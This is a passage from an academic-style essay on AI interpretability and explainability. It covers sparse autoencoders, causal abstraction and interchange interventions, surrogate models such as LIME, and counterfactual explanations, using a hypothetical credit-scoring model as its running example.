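With sparse autoencoders, unlike with probes and bottlenecks, researchers first look for structure in a layer and then name what they find. This method addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and legal text produces the activations (1, 0), DNA sequences (0, 1) and Hebrew (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both legal text and Hebrew, so neither label alone fits it, but each of the three directions corresponds to one kind of input.

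A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions $d_j$ and describes each list of activations z as a sum of a few of them. Training minimizes

$$\Big\lVert z - \sum_j a_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

where $a_j$ is the strength of feature j. The first term penalizes an inaccurate description and the second penalizes the use of many features at once.

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes an early success from 2023, in which researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, using activations from 8 billion data points. Features responded to categories such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. In another test, one language model wrote a short description of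 each feature, and a second used only that description to predict when the feature would be active. The features again scored higher than the neurons.

People can use a description that passes this prediction test to predict when a feature is active, but this is evidence only that they can interpret the feature. The Anthropic researchers also found that switching on particular features changed the model's output in predictable ways, which is evidence that the model uses them. Neither result shows that the named features account for the model's behavior, because the sum of the features only approximates the model's activations, and the part left out may also affect what the model does.

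More recent work questions what the labels describe. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the method relies on more human theory than it appears to. Its users assume that features are rarely active and that each corresponds to a direction. Some versions also assume that a feature is seldom both weak and important. If the network doesn't store its concepts this way, a label may fit the autoencoder's feature perfectly without describing anything the network uses.

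Anthropic's researchers could also choose whether to extract a few coarse features or many fine ones, which Rabiza compares to adjusting the resolution. A coarse feature for legal language might split into one for contracts and one for court rulings. All three labels could fit well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the network has a category of exactly that breadth.

### Swapping values inside a network

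In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm in human terms is faithful to a network's low-level details, and when it is only a plausible story without support. They answer using causal abstraction, which compares a detailed model L, such as a network, with a simple model H, such as a short algorithm.

The comparison needs two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that for every change i covered by ω,

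$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

An experimenter can change the network, run it and translate the result, or she can translate the change and run the algorithm. The condition holds if both methods always give the same answer.

This condition alone is arguably too flexible, as *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) noted. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern had already proposed stricter definitions, and they considered constructive abstraction the cleanest. It sorts the network's neurons into groups that don't overlap, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for the leftovers. The values in each variable's group must determine the value of that variable. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an experimenter without this sorting may know that the two models agree but not where in the network each variable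 is.

For example, a proposed algorithm might add three numbers by computing S = x + y and then S + z. One network stores x + y in a hidden neuron and then adds z, while another stores x + z and then adds y. Both give the correct sum for every input, such as 15 for (4, 5, 6), so their outputs can't show which of them follows the algorithm.

The experimenter can find out with an interchange intervention. She runs the network on a second input, (1, 2, 7), and records the hidden value. Then she runs it on (4, 5, 6), but replaces the hidden value with the recorded one.

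| | Value taken from (1, 2, 7) | Number added from (4, 5, 6) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 1 + 2 = 3 | z = 6 | 9 |
| Network that stores x + y | 1 + 2 = 3 | z = 6 | 9 |
| Network that stores x + z | 1 + 7 = 8 | y = 5 | 13 |

The algorithm predicts 9, so the output of 13 shows that the last network works differently. A single swap can miss this difference, though. If the second input had been (1, 2, 3), the algorithm would have predicted 3 + 6 = 9, and the network that stores x + z would also have produced 4 + 5 = 9. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this share as the degree of abstraction, with 100% meaning an exact match. A share of 95% may be less reassuring than it sounds if the other 5% of swaps all involve the same kind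 of input.

The test is relevant to all three claims about Lucie's score. An engineer might propose that SmartCredit reduces each application to two concepts, "overstretched" and "pays reliably", and calculates the score from them. She could then swap the values of "overstretched" between applicants and predict every new score. If her predictions were right across many varied applicants, the two concepts would account for the scores rather than merely correlate with something inside the network.

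Real networks rarely store a variable in neurons of its own. Suppose one neuron in the adding network holds P = x + y + z, another holds Q = x + y − z, and the output is P. Neither neuron stores the sum S = x + y, but S is half of P + Q, and z is half of P − Q. For (4, 5, 6), P is 15 and Q is 3, so S is 9 and z is 6. The experimenter replaces S with 3, keeps z at 6, and converts back to P = 9 and Q = −3. The output is then 9, as the algorithm predicts. A method called distributed alignment search automates this step by looking for a rotation of a layer's numbers that makes as many swaps as possible produce the predicted output.

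Geiger and his colleagues trained a small network on a task from psychology. In the task, a child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and must indicate whether the objects match in both pairs or neither, or in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, but other primates have so far failed. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. The researchers found no set of neurons in the network that played the role of "the first pair matches", but they found the algorithm's variables after rotating the network's activations.

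### How almost any description can be made to fit

Converting the numbers before a swap creates a new problem. Suppose the network that stores x + z also stores y and an unused copy of x. For (4, 5, 6), its three hidden numbers are 10, 5 and 4, and the output is the sum of the first two. The experimenter rewrites them as S = 4 + 5 = 9, z = 10 − 4 = 6, and x = 4, which loses no information because she can always convert back. She then replaces S with 3 and converts back. The number for y becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the first number is still 6 + 4 = 10. The output is 10 − 1 = 9, exactly as the algorithm predicts. Yet the network still adds x and z first. The x + y came from the experimenter's rewriting, which relied on a number the network does not use.

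Sutter and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for any algorithm and almost any network that performs the same task, provided the rewriting can be as complicated as necessary. Their proof relies mainly on two assumptions. Every layer must preserve all the information in the input, so the rewriting can calculate whatever the algorithm calculates. Each layer must also have some state that leads to each possible output, so the rewriting can always convert back to a state with the right result. They also assume that someone could in principle list the possible inputs, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

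They then showed that a program can learn such mappings in practice. One experiment used sentences that introduce two people, Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana", and the proposed algorithm finds it by noting the order of the names. With a flexible enough mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained language models with random weights. It did so at every model size they tried, including two sizes that never learn the task. A network with random weights hasn't learned to follow the order of names, so the structure must have come largely from the mapping.

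Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to a puzzle in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if running a program only requires a match between physical states and the program's states, then almost any object runs almost any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. Someone can label the first "start", the next "add 4 and 5", and so on, and by that standard the rock has carried out the calculation. David Chalmers replied that the object must have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the program, and that these must affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that never arise. Causal abstraction includes these requirements. The theorem therefore strengthens the puzzle, because the description remains trivial even when every swap works.

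### What a restriction on mappings assumes

The obvious reply is to restrict the mappings, as most researchers already do by allowing only linear ones, which can rotate or stretch the space of a layer's activations but not bend it. This restriction assumes that networks store each concept along a direction, so that a weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the concept is present. Constructive abstraction makes the stronger assumption that each concept has its own neurons. The theorem applies when we drop both assumptions and allow concepts to be stored in any pattern.

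One reason to expect a network to store concepts along directions is that neurons work with weighted sums, so the next layer can use a concept stored this way in a single step. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained language model, and that how close they came roughly followed the model's progress on the task. They find this suggestive but admit they can't justify the intuition formally.

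Not all networks store variables linearly. Researchers trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks represented each symbol as a direction and its position as the length along that direction. A linear mapping can't separate the two when a symbol appears twice. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored a causally important variable nonlinearly. Still, linearity is an assumption, and if it is wrong for SmartCredit, an engineer could conclude that the model lacks a concept it actually uses.

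Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping fits, since the mapping gives an experimenter real control over the output. But they deny that every such description is a good explanation, because people usually want to predict what a system will do in new situations, and a mapping tailored to the old cases doesn't help with that. If a child really compares the two pairs, she should succeed when arrows replace the faces. Similarly, a network that compares a price with two limits should handle prices in Turkish lira as well as Canadian dollars.

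One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The mapping failed when the test sentences contained names it hadn't been trained on. But their flexible mappings worked on new examples of the kind they were trained on, even in random networks. So an engineer needs to test her description of SmartCredit on applicants who differ from the ones she used to find it, such as people from another region or with a new type of loan, and not only on applications held back from the same pile.

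Restricting mappings to linear ones doesn't solve the problem either, because the misleading conversion in the addition example used only addition and subtraction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in real language models. The paper starts with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". A competent model has a direction that separates men from women and another that pushes the verb toward singular or plural. A linear mapping can join them, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes the verb. The model then appears to follow the rule, although the two directions are normally unrelated. The paper calls this combination a parasite feature.

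The rule about verbs is hard to believe, but the second example had seemed plausible. People who add 27 and 64 carry a one, and a benchmark for this kind of research included the hypothesis that language models do too. Rotations alone couldn't find the carried digit in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could. Replacing the carry value from 27 + 64 with the carry value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, changed the model's answer from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

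Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the mapping had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needs the two dimensions to add, though it doesn't prove that the model never uses them, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The same mapping could also be adapted to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carried digit shouldn't do. The researchers suspect that sparse autoencoders might also merge two unrelated directions into one feature, but they haven't tested this.

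These results suggest that it is useful to test removal as well as swapping. If the engineer can control Lucie's score by changing "overstretched", but removing it leaves the scores the same, the engineer has found a way to steer SmartCredit but probably not the reason for the 550.

Even a good description usually fails in a few cases, and someone has to decide whether these are the network's mistakes. Geiger and colleagues say that part of a network represents a property only if it meets conditions much like Freiesleben's coactivation and functional role and can also be wrong about the property. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives the wrong answer. An engineer could say that it misrepresented the pair, or she could describe a slightly different algorithm that has an exception for that pair and that the network follows perfectly. To call the answer an error,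 she has to prefer the simpler description even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that she may have grounds to do so if the simpler description predicts new cases better, or if the larger system treats the answer as something to correct. A lender that wants to say SmartCredit misjudged Lucie has to make the same choice between descriptions.

### Mechanisms or mathematics

Philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation these methods provide. Rabiza thinks they explain networks the way biologists explain a heart, by finding the parts of a mechanism and what each part does. Researchers first break a network's behavior into simpler tasks, then locate the parts that perform them and, where possible, put the parts back together.

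His best example is a 2021 study of curve detectors by researchers at OpenAI. They sorted neurons in the first five convolutional layers of an image classifier into families and traced the connections between them. Simple edge detectors fed into detectors of lines, which fed into detectors of curves. The researchers then took a blank network, set its weights by hand to match this account, and compared it with the original. The handmade curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. This is unusually strong evidence, because a description good enough to build from doesn't depend on a clever mapping. The study also offers the kind of support that Duede found missing from earlier part-by-part readings of networks, although it covers only one small piece of one network.

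Stricter philosophers of mechanism might object that a real mechanism has physical parts. A neuron in a network is usually a number in a table, with no corresponding component on the computer chip. Rabiza replies that an explanation can leave out physical details and still be a "mechanism sketch". He also compares a network to a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a tape and a reading head. We can explain how its parts work together without building one.

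In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman takes the objection further. The same network can run on two different computers, and an explanation of its outputs should hold for both. He concludes that a network is a mathematical object, linked to physical computers but not identical to any of them, and that strictly speaking nothing inside it causes anything. People can still ask how the output would differ if something else were different, but in mathematics such questions can be about impossible situations. When the experimenter replaced 9 with 3 in the adding network, she was in effect asking what the sum would be if 4 + 5 were 3.

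On this view, it is hard to say why explanations run in one direction. People explain Lucie's score by her application, not the reverse. But mathematical relations often hold in both directions, and some programs start from a desired output and calculate the nearest input that would produce it. Buijsman answers that a program has to run its steps in order. On any computer, the application comes first and the score last, and the direction of explanation follows that order.

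Both views recommend the same experiments and predict the same results. The mathematical view has a clearer advantage for facts that don't depend on any particular mechanism. Suppose more women than men carry a disease. Buijsman cites a theorem that any test estimating people's risk of being a carrier must then have at least one of three flaws, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, it gives healthy people of one sex higher average risks than healthy people of the other, or it does the same for carriers. A hospital could inspect every neuron in its network without learning why its test had such a flaw, because no other network could have avoided all three.

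Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the study of networks a "strange science" because its objects are formal, like those of mathematics, but researchers have to investigate them by experiment, as biologists do. They still side with the mechanists and argue that a trained network already contains the explanation of its own behavior. They call a description faithful if it matches the network's internal steps, so a simpler model that only imitates SmartCredit's scores doesn't qualify. But researchers have to translate the description into activations before they can compare it with those steps, so the problem of which translations to allow remains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers have to make assumptions about this.

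Their project also depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of what matters in how such networks behave, given enough time and good explanations. They offer no argument for it, and they say that a convincing case against it should make researchers reconsider their aims. Concepts that matter to a network's behavior and that nobody could ever learn would count against the conjecture, but unfamiliar concepts like AlphaZero's wouldn't refute it if people could learn them.

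How good a description has to be depends on its purpose, even when it uses concepts people know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". An account of SmartCredit that predicts 95% of swaps might be enough for a bank that wants to notice when the network starts behaving oddly, but it would not be enough for one that wants to guarantee that the network never penalizes people for the films they like.

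## Explaining a model with a simpler, partly false one

An engineer who can't inspect the inside of a network that scores credit applications can still send it applications and record the scores. She can then fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to those inputs and outputs and explain the surrogate instead. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, point out that a surrogate learns to predict the opaque model's answers, not the true ones. A good surrogate of a biased credit model will therefore reproduce the bias. How accurately a surrogate imitates the original model is called its fidelity, which is usually lower for simpler surrogates.

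A global surrogate approximates the opaque model for all cases, while a local one approximates it only for cases similar to a given one. The best-known local method is LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), introduced in 2016. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) describes how it works. A program makes many altered copies of a loan application, for example with a different salary or debt, and has the opaque model score each one. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, giving the most influence to the copies most like the original. The applicant or loan officer sees the weights, often as a bar chart.

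### Fitting a sum to a product

Suppose a lender's opaque score is f = x × y, where x is the years an applicant has spent in her job and y is her monthly savings in hundreds. An applicant who has spent two years in her job and saves 300 a month scores 6. The engineer, who doesn't know the formula, gets scores for four altered copies of her application.

| Years (x) | Savings (y) | Opaque score | Surrogate |
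|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 11 |

The two copies with three years average 9 and the two with one year average 3, so each year seems to add 3 points. In the same way, each extra hundred in savings seems to add 2. The weighted sum that fits best is

$$s = 3x + 2y - 6$$

The surrogate gives 6 at (2, 3), which is correct. At (2.1, 3.1) it gives 6.5, and the true score is 6.51. But if the applicant doubles both her years and her savings, the surrogate gives 18 and the true score is 24. With a cut-off of 20, the surrogate would predict a refusal, but the lender would approve her.

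The error follows a simple rule:

$$xy - (3x + 2y - 6) = (x-2)(y-3)$$

The surrogate's error is the product of the two changes. If the applicant changes only her savings, the surrogate is exactly right however much she saves. It goes wrong when both inputs change, because it adds the effects of inputs that the score multiplies. The surrogate is therefore an idealization, since it misstates how the score works as well as leaving out detail.

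### What "x matters more than y" means

A loan officer who sees a bar chart of 3 for years in the job and 2 for savings might tell the applicant that her years in the job matter more than her savings. This is true in the narrow sense that, for this applicant, another year would add 3 points and saving another hundred a month would add 2.

The formula treats both inputs alike, so this doesn't mean that the model gives years more weight. Someone with three years and savings of 200 a month also scores 6, but her surrogate is 2x + 3y − 6, so savings matter more for her. The first applicant's years have a weight of 3 only because her savings are 3, so the contribution shown for her years in the chart depends just as much on her savings.

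The ranking also depends on the units. If the engineer counts savings in steps of 200 instead of 100, the weight on savings rises from 2 to 4 and savings rank first. If the engineer compares percentage changes, the two inputs tie, because a 10% increase in either adds 0.6 points. None of these numbers shows whether people who stay longer in a job are more likely to repay.

Everyone knows what years and savings are, so the example doesn't require translating the model's inputs into familiar terms. Renftle and colleagues treat that translation as a separate problem from simplifying the model. If an input had no human name, the user would learn nothing even from a surrogate with a single term.

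### Whether an explanation has to be true

Most philosophers of science hold that an explanation has to be true. Otherwise, as Páez notes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ptolemy's astronomy would count as explaining the motions of the planets. By this standard, a surrogate that replaces a product with a sum doesn't explain the score.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that networks have true explanations without surrogates, a view Páez presents in *Axe the X in XAI* in order to reject it. They hold that complexity never makes something unexplainable, and that four standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to networks unchanged. On the oldest account, Carl Hempel's, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For a network, the weights serve as the laws and the input supplies the facts. The arithmetic that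 turned 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 into a 31% chance of default would then be an explanation, and the same arithmetic for SmartCredit would only be longer.

Páez makes one good objection, which is that Hempel required laws to be general, while a list of weights describes a single model trained on a single data set. His other main objection is much weaker, because SmartCredit's bank can open the model's file and read the weights. Páez claims that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers or, therefore, know that such a deduction is true. He argues that many different settings of the weights predict equally well. That makes it hard to know in advance which setting training will produce, but the bank can still check which one it is using.

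So there probably is a true explanation in something like Hempel's sense. The trouble is that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher assume a deduction still explains when no one can follow it. They accept this implication, and say their thesis is about what counts as an explanation, not which explanations are good. But when Lucie's bank let her watch the network calculate her score, it gave her an explanation of this kind, and she still didn't know why she got 550.

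Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which he thinks can rest partly on falsehoods. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, he compares very simple surrogate models to the toy models of science, such as Schelling's checkerboard. In his view, a person understands an opaque model if she can use it successfully, which includes working out what would change its output.

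One of his examples is a random forest that classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. Researchers extracted a single decision tree from it. The tree predicted less well than the forest, but people answered more questions correctly about which groups of patients were at risk when they used the tree than when they used a list of rules. The tree also showed how cholesterol and smoking together affected a patient's classification, which is information patients can act on.

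An advantage of this view is that researchers can test whether someone understands. Páez requires such tests before he will call a surrogate a toy model, but many researchers skip them. He cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. Only 36 of the papers included a user study.

But people can pass a test of use while holding a false picture of the model. Someone who has learned 3x + 2y − 6 will correctly answer every question in which only one of the two inputs changes, without knowing that the score multiplies them. She will therefore count as understanding the score unless the test also includes questions in which both inputs change.

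### Surrogates as idealizations

Fleisher thinks surrogates can provide understanding because of their falsehoods, not just in spite of them. Critics call surrogates rationalizations, arguing that a surrogate computes something different from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it, so it probably gives little understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows, since respected scientific models have the same two faults. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules never interact. A well-known model of how vampire bats came to share food assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually.

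He finds three benefits in such falsehoods and argues that LIME has all three. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They show what makes no difference, as when LIME greys out the irrelevant parts of a photograph. They can also hide things that do make a difference, so that people can concentrate on the pattern they care about. For example, LIME ignores what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed completely, which lets her concentrate on the small changes she can realistically make.

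Páez also wants to keep simple surrogates, but he denies that they are idealizations of either of the two main types. Scientists intend to remove the first type once their mathematics improves, whereas removing a surrogate's distortions would just give back the opaque model. The second type keeps only the factors that made the difference. Páez thinks there can be only one correct set of these factors, while many different surrogates fit a model equally well. He also says that surrogates have no "ground truth" to be checked against. This seems wrong, because they can be checked against the opaque model. If two surrogates fit equally well but only one uses the applicant's age, an engineer can change the age and see whether the opaque model's score changes.

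Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how anyone knows that a particular falsehood is harmless. Physicists can check this for the ideal gas law by adding the interactions it leaves out back into the equation term by term. At low pressure and high temperature, the extra terms contribute almost nothing. She contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computing time, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometers and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. That simplification overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modelers later had to remove it.

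Sullivan proposes tests that could separate the two kinds of case for surrogates. Let b be the opaque model and e the surrogate:

- Mapping: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: if X is the full set of features and Y is any group of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, then b(X − Y) = b(X).

Either test can also have a looser version, which requires only that the condition hold with at least some chosen probability.

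The surrogate for x × y fails the mapping test at (4, 6). Suppose a LIME chart for SmartCredit lists Lucie's income and late payments and treats everything else as irrelevant, including the films her contacts like. To try elimination, an engineer would delete the film data from Lucie's file and check whether the bank still refuses her, then do the same with other supposedly irrelevant data. The engineer also has to delete features in groups, because if two features carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both reverses the decision.

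Current methods don't do well by these standards. In one comparison Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the opaque model about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers built classifiers whose most important feature didn't show up in explanations from LIME or SHAP, a related method that divides a prediction among the features. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tried the elimination test. She concludes that failed idealizations are common among the leading methods.

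This evidence is less damaging to Fleisher than it looks. The classifiers with the hidden feature were built as deliberate attacks, so they show that a dishonest lender could mislead its customers, not that an honest lender's charts are wrong. The elimination test also rests on the assumption that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference. The bat model would fail such a test, since population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution. Sullivan adopts this assumption as a working hypothesis and acknowledges other kinds of idealization.

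Fleisher and Sullivan have fairly similar views of current practice. Fleisher admits that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered most in the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare for now. He is mainly arguing that surrogates could sometimes work. His analogy with science leaves out a difference between audiences that Sullivan points out. Physicists know roughly where the gas law stops working, but a loan applicant looking at a bar chart doesn't know how far she can trust it, or even that it is an approximation.

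One remedy is to state the surrogate's limits. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation can be justified within bounds that someone has made explicit and tested. For the score x × y, the engineer could truthfully say that the surrogate, though false, is off by at most 0.25 points as long as neither input changes by more than half a unit.

Oh supports this view by comparing models to human experts, who often judge reliably but reconstruct their reasons afterwards. A skeptic could doubt that the comparison helps, because a good record is a reason to trust an expert's judgments, but not her account of how she made them. By the same reasoning, SmartCredit's accuracy would support its scores but not a LIME chart, which would need its own record of reliability. Oh reports a 2024 finding that many popular explanation methods did no better than assigning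 importance at random, although methods designed for a specific task could be reliable.

### Building a readable model instead

Rudin thinks lenders, courts and hospitals should avoid the problem by using readable models for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article that Páez quotes, she wrote that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the original perfectly, she argued, nobody would need the original. With a readable model, people can read the actual formula used for the decision.

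Her argument works against surrogates meant to stand in for a whole model, but not against more limited statements. "At your present level of savings, each extra year in your job adds 3 points" is exactly true of the score x × y, but no lender could use it in place of the score. So an explanation of an opaque model can be correct, although an applicant can't tell from a LIME chart which of its implications are true.

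The case for readable models therefore depends more on Rudin's other claim, that noisy problems such as lending usually have a readable model that predicts about as well as an opaque one. One of Páez's examples of a toy surrogate is good evidence for this. In 165,000 cases in which judges had to release or detain defendants before trial, a checklist based only on the defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court did about as well as random forests with 64 features. The method used to build the checklist was also competitive with opaque models in 22 other areas. As Páez describes it, the method builds the rule from the cases without having to imitate a forest, so a court with such a checklist would have no reason to use the forest.

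Fleisher agrees that developers have strong reason to choose the readable model when it is comparably accurate. He defends surrogates for tasks such as recognizing images, where a readable model would be much less accurate than the network. A mortgage lender would have to show that the same is true of its own task before relying on his argument.

### Whether explanations help people

Some of the clearest evidence on whether people learn from explanations comes from tasks with a known answer. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports an experiment by Warren and colleagues about blood alcohol, which a standard formula can estimate. Participants studied examples with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or no explanation, then made predictions about new cases. They were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0%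 after none. The best group got fewer than five more answers right per hundred than the group without explanations, and still got more than a third of the cases wrong. The percentages alone can't show whether such a small difference was due to chance.

Kenny and colleagues also describe a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by editing its training data. One group saw information about the data, such as quality problems. A second group saw which features the model relied on, along with surrogate rules. A third group saw both. The third group's retrained models were significantly more accurate than the others, and the second group's were the least accurate. So the surrogate was most useful to people who could also check it against other information.

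Whether an explanation helps also depends on what people can already do. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring, before an experiment, how much useful information an explanation would add to what people use without it, and applies this measure to two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which is hard, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative. Most people can do that by reading it, and the explanations gave them almost no useful information they didn't already have.

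The opposite problem arises when people know nothing about a task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove that explanations then can't improve decisions beyond what people gain from seeing the model's answer. Let X be a case, Y the correct answer, g the model and E an explanation that a program computes from g. Then

$$P(Y \mid X, g, E) = P(Y \mid X, g)$$

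An explanation adds no information about the correct answer beyond what the case and the model already contain. Chen and colleagues also assume that the model's answer is the best prediction it can provide. A person with no intuitions about the task therefore can't do better than copy that answer, with or without an explanation.

They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that the model classified as sports. The alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with sports, and can now predict the model's answers better. A separate theorem allows for this improvement. But unlike a human reader, the alien doesn't know what basketball is, so it can't tell whether the connection makes sense.

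The proof is convincing about choosing the best answer but less convincing about recognizing errors, which it also covers. It assumes full knowledge of the case and the model, but no one can take in everything a model contains. If an explanation showed that an article had barely qualified as sports, even the alien could learn to expect more mistakes in such cases. The alien would still do best to follow the model, but it would know when to be less confident.

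Intuitions can also mislead. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review. The word was a useful clue because the hotels were in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as a street or neighborhood. Most people would think the word irrelevant, and a reader who overruled the model for that reason would have made worse decisions.

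Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, although they say it doesn't directly test the theorems. Participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from that person's age and education. They saw a prediction and a highlighted feature, both of which the researchers had made up. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the words "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", which made the prediction and its explanation hard to judge. These participants agreed with the prediction 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the others.

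The explanation also affected agreement when the prediction stayed the same. Seventy participants believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. They accepted predictions that fitted these beliefs 90.71% of the time when the explanation highlighted education, and 83.57% of the time when it highlighted age. Because the researchers had invented the model, the seven-point difference measures how persuasive the explanations were, not whether they led to better decisions.

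A false explanation is more likely to mislead people if it is persuasive. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to overtrust explanations and systems that seem transparent, and showed in a user study that an explanation can follow the field's best practices and still deceive. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studied explanations of fake reviews, found that explanations that accurately reflect a model's internals can seem arbitrary to users, while the ones they find useful and convincing may have little to do with what the model did. A lender that asked customers which explanations they preferred, and used those, could therefore end up with the false ones.

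## Reasons owed to the people a decision affects

If SmartCredit marked Lucie down for following fans of French film, the bank could truthfully tell her so, and she would know a cause of her refusal. She wouldn't yet have a reason for it, meaning a consideration that favors refusing her and that someone at the bank is prepared to defend. Her debts would be both a cause and a reason if they lowered her score and people with debts like hers often fail to repay. But an experiment on the network can establish only that they are a cause.

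### Three answers the bank could give

The bank could give Lucie the model's weights. This would be a good answer if the model were a scorecard like Hoadley's, because she could redo the sum and look for mistakes. But she has already seen how little she can learn from SmartCredit's weights.

The bank could instead tell her what would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such counterfactual explanations in 2017. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change next time. A program searches for an altered application x′ that makes this quantity small:

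$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here f is the model, y′ is the result the applicant wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from her real application x. The first term penalizes missing the wanted result, and the second penalizes large changes. The program raises λ until the result is close enough to y′, without anyone having to interpret the inside of the model.

For example, the small loan network described earlier refused an applicant because it estimated a 31% chance of default, above the lender's limit of 25%. The applicant earned 40,000, owed 24,000 (60% of earnings) and had missed a fifth of the past year's payments.

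| Change to the application | Estimated chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 29% | Refused |
| Debts of 48% of income | Just under 25% | Approved |
| Income of 55,000, debts still 60% of income | Just under 25% | Approved |
| Income of 46,000, debts still 24,000 | Just under 25% | Approved |

Every row is exactly true of the network, which is an advantage over a surrogate's weights, but the rows are easy to misread. If the lender says only that an income of 55,000 would have been enough, the applicant will probably imagine earning more while owing the same 24,000. But the program changed only her income and held the other inputs fixed, including her ratio of debt to income, which implies debts of 33,000. With her actual debts, she needed an income of only 46,000.

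The lender also has to choose which row to send. The formula favors the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how d compares income with debt. In the network's own units, the debt change is smaller, at 0.12 compared with 0.15 for income. Wachter and her colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If incomes vary twice as much as debt shares, this halves the income change relative to the debt change, so the income change becomes the smaller one.

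A counterfactual also leaves out why the bank cares about an input. "You would have got the mortgage if you hadn't followed any fans of French film" could be as true and precise as a statement about debt. A reason would be more like "You owe more than half your income, and borrowers in that position often fell behind when interest rates rose." Lucie could accept this or answer that her rate is fixed. The bank would then have to address fixed rates, which it would never have to do if it had given her only a list of weights.

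The bank could justify the refusal with a respectable reason that had nothing to do with the score. So a satisfactory answer has to give good grounds for the refusal, and those grounds have to be what actually caused it.

### Rules that make no sense even when disclosed

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people confuse two complaints about models. A model is inscrutable if nobody can understand its rules. It is unintuitive if people can understand the rules but can't see why they should hold. Simplifying or disclosing a model addresses only the first complaint.

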